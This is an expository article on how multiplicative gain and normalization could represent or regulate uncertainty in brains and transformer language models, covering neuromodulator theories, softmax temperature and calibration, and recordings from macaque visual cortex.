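# Global gain control as an uncertainty mechanism in brains and transformers

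## What gain, normalization and uncertainty mean in brains and in transformers

Gain is the factor by which a system multiplies its input. Turning up a volume knob raises the gain, which makes every note louder in the same proportion without changing the tune. Neurons also have gain. The same stimulus can drive a cell strongly at one moment and weakly at another, depending on the animal's attention, its arousal and the activity of surrounding cells. Some neuroscientists have proposed that brains use these changes to represent or adjust their uncertainty. Large language models contain something that looks similar. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which make a model's next-word prediction more or less confident mainly by changing a number that divides its scores for all possible next words.

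Whether one number that multiplies everything could control confidence is largely a mathematical question, and for a single next-word prediction the answer is yes. We need experiments to find out whether brains or trained language models actually work this way. Those experiments are hard to follow unless the terms are clear, because neuroscience and machine learning use several of the same words for different things.

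### Gain in a neuron

An experimenter can measure a neuron's input-output curve by injecting steady currents of increasing strength and plotting the spikes per second against the current. The curve stays at zero up to some threshold and then climbs, and the steepness of the climb is the gain.

Extra excitation or inhibition slides this curve to the left or right, so that the neuron needs less or more current to reach a given firing rate. That is an additive change. A change in gain tips the curve, so that each extra unit of current buys more or fewer spikes than before. A simple model neuron has one parameter for each effect:

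firing rate = max(0, g × input + b)

Changing b slides the curve and changing g tips it. (If b is not zero, changing g also moves the threshold somewhat, which is one reason real data are rarely a clean case of either.)

Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002), in *Gain Modulation from Background Synaptic Input*, reduced the gain of neurons, the slope of their input-output curves, in slices of rat cortex. Neurons in a slice receive little input from one another, so the experimenters used a computer to feed each cell simulated background input, with excitation and inhibition roughly cancelling. They measured the input-output curve at several levels of background. In one neuron the slope fell from 34.4 spikes per second per nanoampere with no background to 25.2 at a standard level, 17.5 at twice that level and 12.7 at three times. Of 18 neurons, 15 showed a consistent decrease. Background input makes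 a cell's membrane leakier and adds noise. Leakiness alone only shifted the curve sideways, so the noise had to change as well for the gain to fall.

Outside the slice, researchers don't control the current, but they can still separate the two kinds of change. They plot each neuron's response under one condition against its response to the same stimulus under another, and fit a line. A slope other than 1 means multiplication, and an intercept other than 0 means addition. *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing* applies this test to drugs that act on one type of receptor for acetylcholine, a neuromodulator (a chemical that changes how large groups of neurons respond). Activating the receptor produced an average slope of 2.05, with 91% of neurons above 1. Blocking it produced an average slope of 0.78. The intercepts did not shift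 systematically in either case, so the drugs changed gain.

Multiplying every neuron's response by the same factor preserves the ratios between them. If one neuron fires twice as much as its neighbour and the gain of both falls by half, it still fires twice as much. Subtracting the same number of spikes from both would change that ratio. Global gain, a gain factor shared by a whole population, can therefore strengthen or weaken the population's response without changing its pattern.

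### Divisive normalization

One well-studied way for a population to come under a shared gain is divisive normalization, in which each neuron's drive is divided by a constant plus the summed drive of a pool of neurons around it. In the version that *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* gives as the simplest form, with squared drives, the response of neuron i is

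Rᵢ = Dᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ Dⱼ²)

Here D is the drive a neuron receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over the whole pool, including neuron i. Other models apply the exponent differently. For example, *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) leaves the drives unsquared and raises the whole ratio to a power.

The constant σ prevents division by zero when there is no input, and it also sets the input strength at which responses begin to level off. Its measured value in the primary visual cortex is around 0.1. If a neuron is the only active member of its pool, its response is 0.2 at a drive of 0.05, 0.5 at a drive of 0.1, and 0.96 at a drive of 0.5, close to the maximum of 1. When total drive is well below σ, the denominator hardly changes, so the response depends on the strength of the neuron's own input, but when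 total drive is well above σ, the response is close to the neuron's share of the total and depends little on the absolute strength of the input.

Neighbours now affect a neuron's response even if they send no direct signal about the stimulus. If a second neuron with a drive of 0.5 becomes active in the same pool, the response of the neuron with a drive of 0.1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.04. All neurons in the pool share the same denominator, so it acts as a global gain that falls as the pool becomes more active.

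### The last steps of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. After the last layer, the model normalizes this vector, multiplies it by a matrix and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

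The older form of normalization is LayerNorm. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset:

LayerNorm(x) = w × (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + c

The weights w and offsets c have one value per entry, and ε is a small constant for numerical safety. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper form, RMSNorm, which drops the subtraction and the offset:

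RMSNorm(x) = w × x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

In Zhang and Sennrich's tests, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. Many recent models use it. In both methods, the normalization scale is the number in the denominator. Zhang and Sennrich use "gain" for the learned weights w, which are fixed after training and differ from entry to entry. But the gain that matters for confidence is the reciprocal of the normalization scale, which is shared by all entries and recomputed for every token.

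Next the model multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often dissect, this step goes from 768 numbers to 50,257. Finally the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It is not obvious that the normalization scale could control anything, because the length of the final residual stream vector, taken alone, does not affect the output of RMSNorm. Doubling every entry of the vector also doubles its RMS, so the two cancel. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, state the general rule that RMSNorm gives the same output for x and for any positive multiple of x. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds that the output always lies on one ellipsoid,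 whose shape depends only on the learned weights.

Normalization preserves the final vector's direction, and changing that direction can still scale the logits. Suppose part of the vector points in directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Enlarging that part has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the whole vector, so normalization divides everything by a larger number, including the part that determines the logits. In an idealized case with RMSNorm, adding a component that the unembedding ignores, at right angles to the rest and √3 times as long, doubles the total length, by Pythagoras, and so halves every logit. With LayerNorm the scaling is slightly less exact, because the learned offset c adds a fixed amount to each logit that normalization does not scale.

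### Temperature and entropy

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits changes these to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model assigns less probability to the top one.

Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the distribution is. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

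| Gain | Temperature | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

Temperature, a setting that many chatbot interfaces offer developers, divides all the logits, so it is the reciprocal of gain. Adding 5 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A change shared by all tokens can therefore affect the probabilities only if it multiplies the logits.

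The pattern in the table is general. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that when gain g multiplies the logits, entropy changes at the rate

dH/dg = −g × Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A variance is never negative, so entropy can never rise as gain rises, and it stays flat only if all the logits are tied. In the example, at a gain of 1, the variance is 0.42, so a 1% increase in gain removes about 0.004 nats.

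They also prove a result that bears more directly on why a shared gain might be useful. A linear adjustment makes each new logit a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. If the adjustment must never change which token ranks first, the only way it can affect the probabilities is by multiplying all the logits by the same positive number. So a system limited to linear adjustments needs a shared gain to change its confidence without changing its answer. The result implies that few alternatives are as simple, but not that training or evolution will find this one.

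The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. Language models apply temperature separately at each step, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which a higher temperature makes the whole sequence *less* varied over part of the temperature range. The first token is almost a coin flip. The slightly likelier option leads to another near coin flip, and the other leads to a nearly certain second token. Raising the temperature makes the model choose the less likely option more often, so the second token becomes more predictable. How often this happens in real models is an open question, but entropy per token and variety per paragraph are different quantities.

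### Calibration

Entropy does not show whether a model's confident predictions are correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

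ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, its ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.10. A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 and is right 65% of the time has an ECE of zero.

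Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of their day were overconfident. They also found that dividing all the logits by a single temperature, fitted on labelled examples held back from training, was surprisingly effective at correcting this on most datasets, which is evidence that a global gain can improve calibration. However, the fitted temperature is the same for every input, so it can correct a model that is too confident on average but can't adjust for the difficulty of a particular input. The mechanisms proposed for brains, and the neurons found in language models, are more interesting because their gain can change from one input to the next.

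For language models, Mattei and Loureiro distinguish next-token calibration (for example, whether tokens given a probability of 0.3 turn up 30% of the time) from semantic calibration, which concerns whether answers to questions are correct. They note that models tend to be reasonably well calibrated in both senses after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning tend to disrupt this calibration.

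### Three meanings of uncertainty, and two things to do with it

In sensory neuroscience, uncertainty usually means the spread of an estimate. If an animal sees a faint striped pattern many times, noise in its visual system makes the best estimate of the stripes' angle differ slightly each time. The noisier the signal, the wider the range of angles compatible with it. Hénaff and colleagues use the word in this sense.

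The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how widely a model spreads its probability, which is different from the chance that its answer is wrong. After "My favourite colour is", a good model should have high entropy, since many continuations are fine. After "The capital of Australia is", a poor model might put nearly all its probability on "Sydney", giving low entropy and a wrong answer. Users generally care about the chance of error, which is harder to estimate than entropy because it depends on the world as well as on the model. Gain directly affects entropy, but it makes confidence more trustworthy only if it tends to be low when the model is likely to be wrong.

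Representing uncertainty is different from regulating it, and this distinction applies to all the evidence. A system represents uncertainty if some quantity inside it varies with uncertainty in a way that other parts of the system could use. It regulates uncertainty if some quantity inside it changes how uncertain the output is. For example, setting a chatbot's temperature to 2 regulates its entropy on every question, but doesn't represent uncertainty, because the setting stays the same however uncertain the chatbot is. An internal signal could also represent uncertainty without regulating it, if it tracked difficulty perfectly but had no effect on the answer.

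Hénaff and colleagues propose that gain variability, or how much a neuron's gain fluctuates over repeated showings of the same stimulus, encodes how uncertain the stimulus is. This is a claim about representation. Stolfo and colleagues write of models that both "represent and regulate" uncertainty, but their central experiments concern regulation, since they alter neurons and measure the effect on the output. Recording activity alongside a stimulus can support a claim about representation, but a claim about regulation requires changing the gain and showing that confidence changes with it.

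## Theories of how neural gain could carry or control uncertainty

The main theories of neural gain also differ on whether gain represents uncertainty or regulates it. Theories that grew out of research on neuromodulators mostly treat gain as a control. Raising it changes how reliably an animal detects a signal or how firmly the animal sticks to its best option. Theories that grew out of research on perception treat gain as information about how far to trust a signal. The two groups also differ on whether high gain goes with certainty or with doubt.

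### Gain as the slope of a model neuron

Stimulant drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) improve people's scores on tests of sustained attention. They also raise levels of noradrenaline and dopamine, two neuromodulators from the chemical family called catecholamines, which make neurons respond more strongly to excitation and inhibition alike. Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, set out to connect these facts. They modelled a neuron's activation with a logistic curve:

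activation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Gx + B)))

Here x is the net input, B is a fixed bias and G is the gain. Higher gain widens the difference between the responses to excitatory and inhibitory inputs. With B at −1, the value they used, raising G from 1 to 2 increases the activation from 0.73 to 0.95 for an excitatory input of 2 and lowers it from 0.12 to 0.05 for an inhibitory input of −1.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proved that changing a neuron's gain does not make it better at telling signal from noise. When the input is noisy, the signal sometimes produces a weaker input than its absence does. The logistic curve always rises, so it keeps all inputs in the same order whatever the gain, and any cut-off on the output picks out the same trials as some cut-off on the input. Gain can therefore change which cut-off is best, but not how well the best one separates signal from noise.

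When more noise enters between two neurons in a row, raising the gain of the first gives the second a cleaner input. The higher gain widens the gap between the first neuron's typical responses with and without the signal (from 0.61 to 0.91 in the example), while the noise that enters afterwards stays the same size. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called this the chain effect. It matters for several later theories because gain improves reliability only if some of the noise enters after the gain is applied.

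They tested the idea on a simulated attention task in which letters appear one at a time and the subject reports when two in a row match. They trained a small recurrent network on the task, then added noise and adjusted its level and the response threshold until the network made about as many errors as people do without methylphenidate. Raising the gain from 1.0 to 1.1 then cut the network's misses from 13.0% to 6.6%, while false alarms barely changed, from 0.75% to 0.78%. In human subjects, methylphenidate had cut misses from 11.7% to 5.5%, while false alarms went from 0.6% to 0.5%.

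The close match in misses is weak evidence, since the modellers fitted the baseline and chose the size of the gain change. The steady rate of false alarms in both the network and the people is more interesting, because a subject who simply became readier to respond would miss fewer targets but also raise more false alarms.

High gain might also have drawbacks. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues speculated that it could make responses stereotyped, which is a handicap in new surroundings, and that it could eliminate weak signals early in processing that would have been useful at later stages.

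### Adaptive gain theory

The cortex gets all its noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine) from the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus with only about 16,000 neurons on each side in humans. Its fibres reach most of the brain, so it could plausibly apply one gain signal to very many neurons. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) bases its adaptive gain theory on recordings from waking monkeys, which showed two patterns of locus coeruleus activity. In the phasic mode, the neurons fire in bursts when the animal identifies a target, and it performs well. In the tonic mode, baseline firing is higher, the bursts disappear and the animal is easily distracted.

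According to the theory, a burst helps because of its timing. The neurons that accumulate evidence for a decision may sit several stages before the ones that produce a movement, and each stage would add delay and noise if it had to accumulate the evidence again. When the decision neurons cross their threshold, they trigger a burst that raises gain throughout the network. They are highly active at that moment, so their activity largely determines what the later stages do. The network then approximates one with a single decision stage, which can choose between two options as fast as possible for a given level of accuracy.

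In the tonic mode, gain stays high even when there is nothing to detect, which could make behaviour more erratic. Suppose an animal responds whenever the logistic neuron's activation passes 0.88, and the only input is noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a gain of 1, the noise has to exceed 3 to trigger a response, which happens about once in 740 moments. At a gain of 1.5, it has to exceed only 2, which happens about once in 44. A real signal of strength 4 also triggers a response more often, 98% of the time instead of 84%. A burst that raises gain only after a decision would provide this improvement in detection without most of the false alarms.

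Aston-Jones and Cohen argue that this distractibility is useful when the current task has stopped paying, because an animal that responds to almost anything may come across something better. They describe a uniform rise in gain as "tantamount to increasing noise". They also proposed that two frontal areas, which track rewards and costs, select the mode according to this rule:

engagement = [1 − logistic(short-term utility)] × logistic(long-term utility)

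High engagement favours the phasic mode and low engagement the tonic mode. Utility combines rewards and costs, averaged over seconds (short-term) or minutes (long-term). If a task has been rewarding for minutes (utility 2) but then goes badly for a few seconds (utility −2), engagement is 0.78 and the animal tries harder. If both are −2, engagement falls to 0.10 and the animal looks for alternatives.

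However, the equation also gives 0.10 when both utilities are 2, which, taken literally, means that an animal doing well would be no more engaged than one that is failing. It works better as a sketch of how a brief lapse and a lasting decline could have opposite effects than as a model to fit to data.

The recordings fit the broader account. When experimenters switched the rewarded stimulus, bursts to the old target faded, and baseline firing rose and stayed high until bursts appeared for the new target. But Aston-Jones and Cohen acknowledged that no model had yet shown that tonic activity improves performance when better rewards are available outside the task. Their theory also makes payoff the trigger, which differs from uncertainty because an animal can be certain that a task is no longer worth doing.

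### Noradrenaline as inverse temperature

Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, approached noradrenaline from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. Learning algorithms have settings that engineers usually tune by trial and error, and Doya proposed that neuromodulators tune the equivalent settings in brains. Serotonin would control how far ahead the animal looks, acetylcholine how fast it learns, and noradrenaline how random its choices are. A common rule for choosing among actions is

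P(action i) = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

where Qᵢ is the estimated value of action i. This is the softmax function again, with values in place of logits and β, the inverse temperature, as the gain. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.5, an agent with a β of 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and an agent with a β of 5 picks it 92% of the time.

The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's course notes, *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, summarize Doya's 2002 version of the theory and justify the rule. The rule maximizes the average value of the chosen actions plus a bonus for the entropy of the choices, and the bonus is larger when β is low. Varied choices are most useful early in learning, so engineers usually raise β as learning proceeds.

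Doya's hypothesis predicts that more noradrenaline should make choices more consistent. It only describes how β is regulated. For β to reflect the animal's uncertainty, something else has to measure that uncertainty and adjust β to match. Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002) built an artificial agent that does this. It keeps a running estimate of how its environment behaves, gradually forgets old observations, and adjusts the randomness of its choices when it detects change. The method balanced exploration and exploitation well in maze tasks.

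### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

A prediction can fail because the cue is not perfectly reliable or because the situation has changed. In *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, Yu and Dayan (2005) proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty, which is the known unreliability of a cue in a familiar situation, while noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty, which arises when the situation seems to have changed.

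By Bayes' rule, the more often an animal expects a cue to be wrong, the less it should conclude from each failure. Suppose the animal starts with a 5% suspicion that the cue has stopped being informative and is now right only half the time. If the cue used to be right 95% of the time, one failure raises the suspicion to 34%, and three in a row raise it to 98%. If the cue used to be right only 70% of the time, one failure raises the suspicion to 8%, and three in a row raise it to 20%.

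Yu and Dayan's model turns this into a rule for when to abandon the current belief about which cue matters:

NE > ACh / (0.5 + ACh)

NE, the noradrenaline signal, represents the probability that the situation has changed. ACh, the acetylcholine signal, represents the probability that the cue is wrong even if nothing has changed. The animal switches when NE reaches a threshold that rises with ACh, from 0.17 when ACh is 0.1 to 0.375 when ACh is 0.3. This rule predicts that a drug that weakens the noradrenaline signal should make an animal keep following a cue that no longer works, while one that weakens the acetylcholine signal should make it give up on a good cue too soon.

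On this account, both chemicals should reduce the influence of prior expectations and increase the influence of incoming evidence. The theory is mainly about what the chemicals signal, and it includes gain only as one way to shift that balance.

### Gain as the reliability of an error signal

Precision weighting gives gain a more exact role. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so a reliable signal has high precision. An ideal observer who combines a prediction with an observation uses

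new estimate = prediction + [kₛ / (kₛ + kₚ)] × (observation − prediction)

where kₛ is the precision of the observation and kₚ the precision of the prediction. Say an animal expects an object at 10 degrees to the right, with a variance of 2, and sees it at 16 degrees. If vision has a variance of 1, the estimate moves to 14. If vision is poorer, with a variance of 4, it moves only to 12.

In *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, Feldman and Friston (2010) proposed that the brain sets precision through the gain of the neurons that signal prediction errors. In their account, attending to something means expecting precise signals from it. They simulated a test in which a cue shows where a target is likely to appear. The cue raised the expected precision of signals from that location, and the simulated observer responded faster to targets there.

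In this theory, high gain on a signal means that the signal is reliable, but the animal may still be unsure of its conclusion. The weight on new evidence, which is the fraction in brackets, rises when the evidence becomes more reliable, as when eyesight improves. It also rises when the animal becomes less confident in its own predictions, because kₚ falls. In both cases, new evidence moves the estimate further.

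### Probabilistic population codes

A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time it responds to the same stimulus, and the variance of the count tends to grow in proportion to its mean. Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) argued that this variability lets a population of neurons represent a probability distribution over possible stimuli, and lets the brain combine such distributions by addition.

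To see why, take a population in which neuron i responds most to a stripe orientation sᵢ. Its average spike count is g × fᵢ(s), where g is a gain shared by the whole population and fᵢ is a bell-shaped tuning curve of width a:

fᵢ(s) = exp(−(s − sᵢ)² / 2a²)

Assume that the spike counts rᵢ are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Multiplying the probabilities of all the counts and taking the logarithm gives

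ln P(r | s) = Σᵢ rᵢ ln fᵢ(s) − g Σᵢ fᵢ(s) + terms that do not depend on s

If the preferred orientations are closely and evenly spaced, the second sum is the same for every s, so it can't favour one orientation over another. That leaves

ln P(r | s) = −Σᵢ rᵢ (s − sᵢ)² / 2a² + constant

As a function of s, this is the logarithm of a normal distribution. Its mean is the average preferred orientation, with each neuron counting in proportion to its spikes, and its variance is

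variance = a² / Σᵢ rᵢ

If an observer starts out thinking all orientations are equally likely, this distribution is the correct belief about the stimulus. Doubling the gain doubles the average total number of spikes and so halves the variance. If the tuning curves are 20 degrees wide, 100 spikes give a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, while 200 spikes give a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees.

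The gain g has dropped out of the formula, so other brain areas can read the code without a separate estimate of it. The number of spikes already carries the reliability. Two sources can be combined by adding their spikes neuron by neuron, provided the populations have matching tuning curves. Suppose vision contributes 100 spikes centred on 10 degrees and touch contributes 50 centred on 16. The sum is 150 spikes, which give an estimate of 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees, the same result as Bayes' rule.

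These results depend on the type of noise. If every neuron had Gaussian noise of a fixed size, doubling the gain would cut the variance to a quarter, and adding the responses would no longer be the best way to combine them.

The gain also has to act before the noise, as in the chain effect. When a neuron doubles its firing rate, each extra spike carries a little more evidence about the stimulus, but doubling the spike count after the spikes have occurred adds no evidence. A brain area that treated the inflated count as real would halve its estimate of the variance without becoming any more accurate, and so would be overconfident.

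### Dividing each input by its prediction

The same property of neural noise can explain why brains would divide at all. Chalk, Masset and colleagues (2017), in *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields*, consider a network that has to work out which causes produced its inputs. A ringing sound might come from the phone or the doorbell, and a vibration in the pocket points to the phone. The network starts with a guess about how strongly each cause is present and keeps adjusting it until it reaches the most likely combination. If the inputs have Poisson noise, the adjustment for cause i is proportional to

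Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × (sⱼ / ŝⱼ − 1)

where sⱼ is the size of input j, ŝⱼ is the size that the current guesses predict, and wⱼᵢ is how strongly cause i drives that input. The network divides every input by its prediction.

This is a form of precision weighting. The term in brackets equals (sⱼ − ŝⱼ) / ŝⱼ, and since the variance of a Poisson input equals its mean, this is the prediction error divided by the expected variance. The term is 1 if the network predicts 4 spikes and gets 8, but only 0.04 if it predicts 100 and gets 104. Both errors are four spikes, but the first is two standard deviations and the second is less than half of one. Chalk and colleagues show that the network should subtract the prediction instead if the noise is the same size at every signal strength.

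The gain here is not global, because each input has its own divisor. When the phone vibrates, ringing activates the neuron for "someone at the door" much less, but a knock activates it as strongly as before. In simulations, the network's tuning curves shifted away from an overlapping stimulus, much as they do in recordings from cat visual cortex. A fixed filter followed by a threshold could not reproduce this shift. The standard divisive normalization model, which uses a shared denominator, describes the network's behaviour only for a class of simple stimuli. The argument from reliability is therefore a good reason for division, but a weaker reason for dividing everything by the same number.

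### Where the theories conflict

| Theory | What a high value means | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aston-Jones and Cohen, bursts of noradrenaline | The animal has just reached a decision | Fast, accurate responses |
| Aston-Jones and Cohen, high baseline noradrenaline | The current task no longer pays | Distraction and exploration |
| Doya, noradrenaline | High inverse temperature | More consistent choice of the best-valued option |
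| Yu and Dayan, noradrenaline | The situation may have changed | Faster revision of beliefs |
| Precision weighting, gain of error neurons | The signal is reliable | The signal moves the estimate further |
| Ma and colleagues, gain of a sensory population | The estimate is precise | The estimate counts for more when combined with others |

When a rat's usual lever suddenly stops delivering food, Yu and Dayan expect its noradrenaline to rise because the situation has probably changed. Aston-Jones and Cohen expect baseline noradrenaline to rise because the lever is no longer rewarding, and they expect the rat to start trying other things. But if noradrenaline sets β, as Doya proposed, a rise would make the rat press the old lever more consistently for as long as its value estimates still favoured that lever. To explore by choosing more randomly, the rat would need a lower β, and therefore less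 noradrenaline.

Noradrenaline is not part of the theory of population codes. But if a rise in noradrenaline increased the gain of sensory neurons, downstream areas would treat those neurons' estimates as more certain just when the rat has reason to doubt what it knows.

Researchers who start from adaptive gain theory disagree about the effects of high gain. *Focus Versus Breadth* (Eldar, 2014) compares brain-wide gain to the contrast control on a picture. High contrast keeps the darkest features and loses the subtle ones, so high gain should narrow processing to whatever the brain already represents most strongly, and low gain should let it integrate more widely. Aston-Jones and Cohen instead expect a lasting rise in gain to make an animal responsive to almost any stimulus. Eldar's prediction assumes that neurons inhibit one another, so that a stronger response in one suppresses the others.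 Without that competition, higher gain lets more signals through. A brain-wide rise in gain could therefore produce focus in one circuit and distraction in another.

### Attempts to reconcile them

Separating bursts of noradrenaline from baseline activity removes part of the conflict between the theories. The OIST notes link bursts to exploiting the best-known option and high baseline activity to exploring others. Doya's inverse temperature could then describe the bursts, and the other theories could describe the baseline. However, a statement such as "noradrenaline was high" would no longer predict anything unless it specified the period.

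Yu and Dayan's original theory has difficulty explaining bursts, because familiar stimuli trigger them in well-trained animals that have no reason to think the world has changed. Dayan and Yu extended the theory in *Norepinephrine and Neural Interrupts*, where they proposed that a burst marks an unexpected event within a task and interrupts whatever processing is under way. Even a familiar target can be unexpected if it appears rarely.

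Precision weighting is a more satisfying answer because one equation produces both high gain and high uncertainty. An animal that suspects a change is unsure of its predictions, so it should give more weight to incoming evidence. Gain on the evidence can therefore rise along with uncertainty about the animal's model of the world. This reconciles Yu and Dayan's account with the theories in which gain means reliability. It does not help Doya's hypothesis, because β multiplies values that the animal has already learned and should now doubt.

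A more recent proposal, *An Integrative Theory of the Noradrenaline System*, replaces all these quantities with expected information gain, or how much an animal expects to learn (a different sense of the word "gain"). In simulations, agents that estimated this quantity did better in changing environments. They explored by seeking out informative options instead of choosing more randomly, dropped bad habits sooner and learned faster after a change. The theory covers both bursts and baseline activity. Explaining so much with one variable makes it hard to refute, unless experimenters can measure how much the animal expected to learn without inferring it from the behaviour they want to explain.

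### Evidence that could tell them apart

Tasks in which the rewards sometimes switch can separate learning from choice. Researchers can use an animal's sequence of choices to estimate both its β and its learning rate, which is how far each outcome moves its expectations. Doya hypothesizes that noradrenaline affects β, while acetylcholine controls the learning rate. On Yu and Dayan's account, noradrenaline should matter for learning, especially after the rewards switch.

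Plat, Chevallier and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal noradrenaline supports adaptive learning-rate adjustment in probabilistic reversal learning*, studied rats in a task of this kind. A good learner should update slowly when outcomes are merely noisy and quickly when the odds keep changing. The researchers inhibited the pathway from the locus coeruleus to the orbitofrontal cortex, one of the areas that Aston-Jones and Cohen expected to track reward. According to *How the brain tunes its learning rate under uncertainty*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), this changed the learning rate as a theoretical model had predicted and had no effect where the model predicted none.

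This result counts against Doya's theory that acetylcholine alone sets the learning rate, and fits the idea that noradrenaline responds to change. It also fits precision weighting, because a learning rate multiplies prediction errors and is therefore a gain. But the experiment examined only one pathway, and noradrenaline could still control the randomness of choice elsewhere in the brain.

Detection tasks could test when noradrenaline raises gain. If it mainly protects signals from later noise, more noradrenaline should reduce misses without changing false alarms. If it raises gain all the time while the response threshold stays fixed, hits and false alarms should increase together. In people, such tests usually rely on drugs or on pupil size, which tracks the firing of the locus coeruleus in monkeys, and neither method shows which circuits changed gain.

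Testing theories of population codes requires recording from many sensory neurons at once. If Ma and colleagues are right, the population should support a more precise estimate on trials with more total spikes, and the animal should rely on that estimate more. The same recordings can test the rival proposal by Hénaff and colleagues that gain variability carries the uncertainty.

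## Recordings of gain and uncertainty in visual cortex

Electrodes record spikes, so researchers have to infer a neuron's gain from its spike counts. Because spiking is partly random, those counts would vary across repeats of the same stimulus even if the gain were constant. Any test of whether gain variability encodes uncertainty must first separate this random variation from the remaining variation, which can reflect changes in gain.

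### Separating gain from random spiking

The standard tool is the modulated Poisson model, which *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability* (Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow, 2026) credits to Robbe Goris and colleagues. In this model, the firing rate is the product of a drive that depends only on the stimulus and a gain that averages 1 and changes from one presentation to the next. Given the rate, the spike count follows a Poisson distribution.

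Suppose a stimulus produces λ spikes on average and the gain has a standard deviation of v, which is the gain variability. On a trial with gain G, the expected count is Gλ and the variance around it is also Gλ. Averaged over trials, that random spiking contributes a variance of λ. The expected count itself also varies between trials, with a variance of v²λ². The total is

variance of the spike count = λ + v²λ²

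With a gain variability of 0.25, a stimulus that produces 1 spike on average has a variance of 1.06, barely more than random spiking alone would produce. At 10 spikes the variance is 16.25, and at 100 spikes it is 725. If the extra fluctuations added spikes instead of multiplying the response, they would contribute the same variance at every response level. Researchers can therefore estimate v by showing stimuli that drive the neuron to different degrees and measuring how fast the variance grows with the mean.

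### Uncertainty about orientation

In the original model, each neuron had a single gain variability. Hénaff and colleagues proposed that a neuron's gain variability is instead higher when the stimulus is more uncertain. They tested this on recordings from 78 neurons in anaesthetized macaques, some in the primary visual cortex (V1) and others in the next area, V2. Neurons in both areas respond best to edges or stripes at a particular orientation.

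Each stimulus mixed up to nine drifting gratings (striped patterns) whose orientations clustered around a central one. The mixtures varied across 16 central directions of drift, five levels of spread and two levels of contrast (100% and 33%). Each lasted a second and was usually shown ten times per neuron. A wide spread makes the central orientation harder to judge because the image is ambiguous. Low contrast also makes it harder to judge, by weakening the signal relative to the noise in the visual system.

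To measure uncertainty, Hénaff and colleagues used the inverse of Fisher information, which indicates how precisely an ideal observer could work out the orientation from the neuron's response. For a neuron with Poisson spiking,

Fisher information = average over θ of h′(θ)² / h(θ)

where h(θ) is the mean response to orientation θ and h′(θ) is how steeply that response changes as the stimulus rotates. If the response to every orientation halves, the information halves too, so the uncertainty doubles. The formula uses only average responses, so fluctuations in gain can't inflate the uncertainty estimate and create a correlation automatically.

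In one example neuron, cutting the contrast roughly halved the response to the narrowest mixture. Fisher information fell from 7.03 to 2.46, so uncertainty nearly tripled, and gain variability rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Across all ten combinations of spread and contrast, the correlation between uncertainty and gain variability was 0.90.

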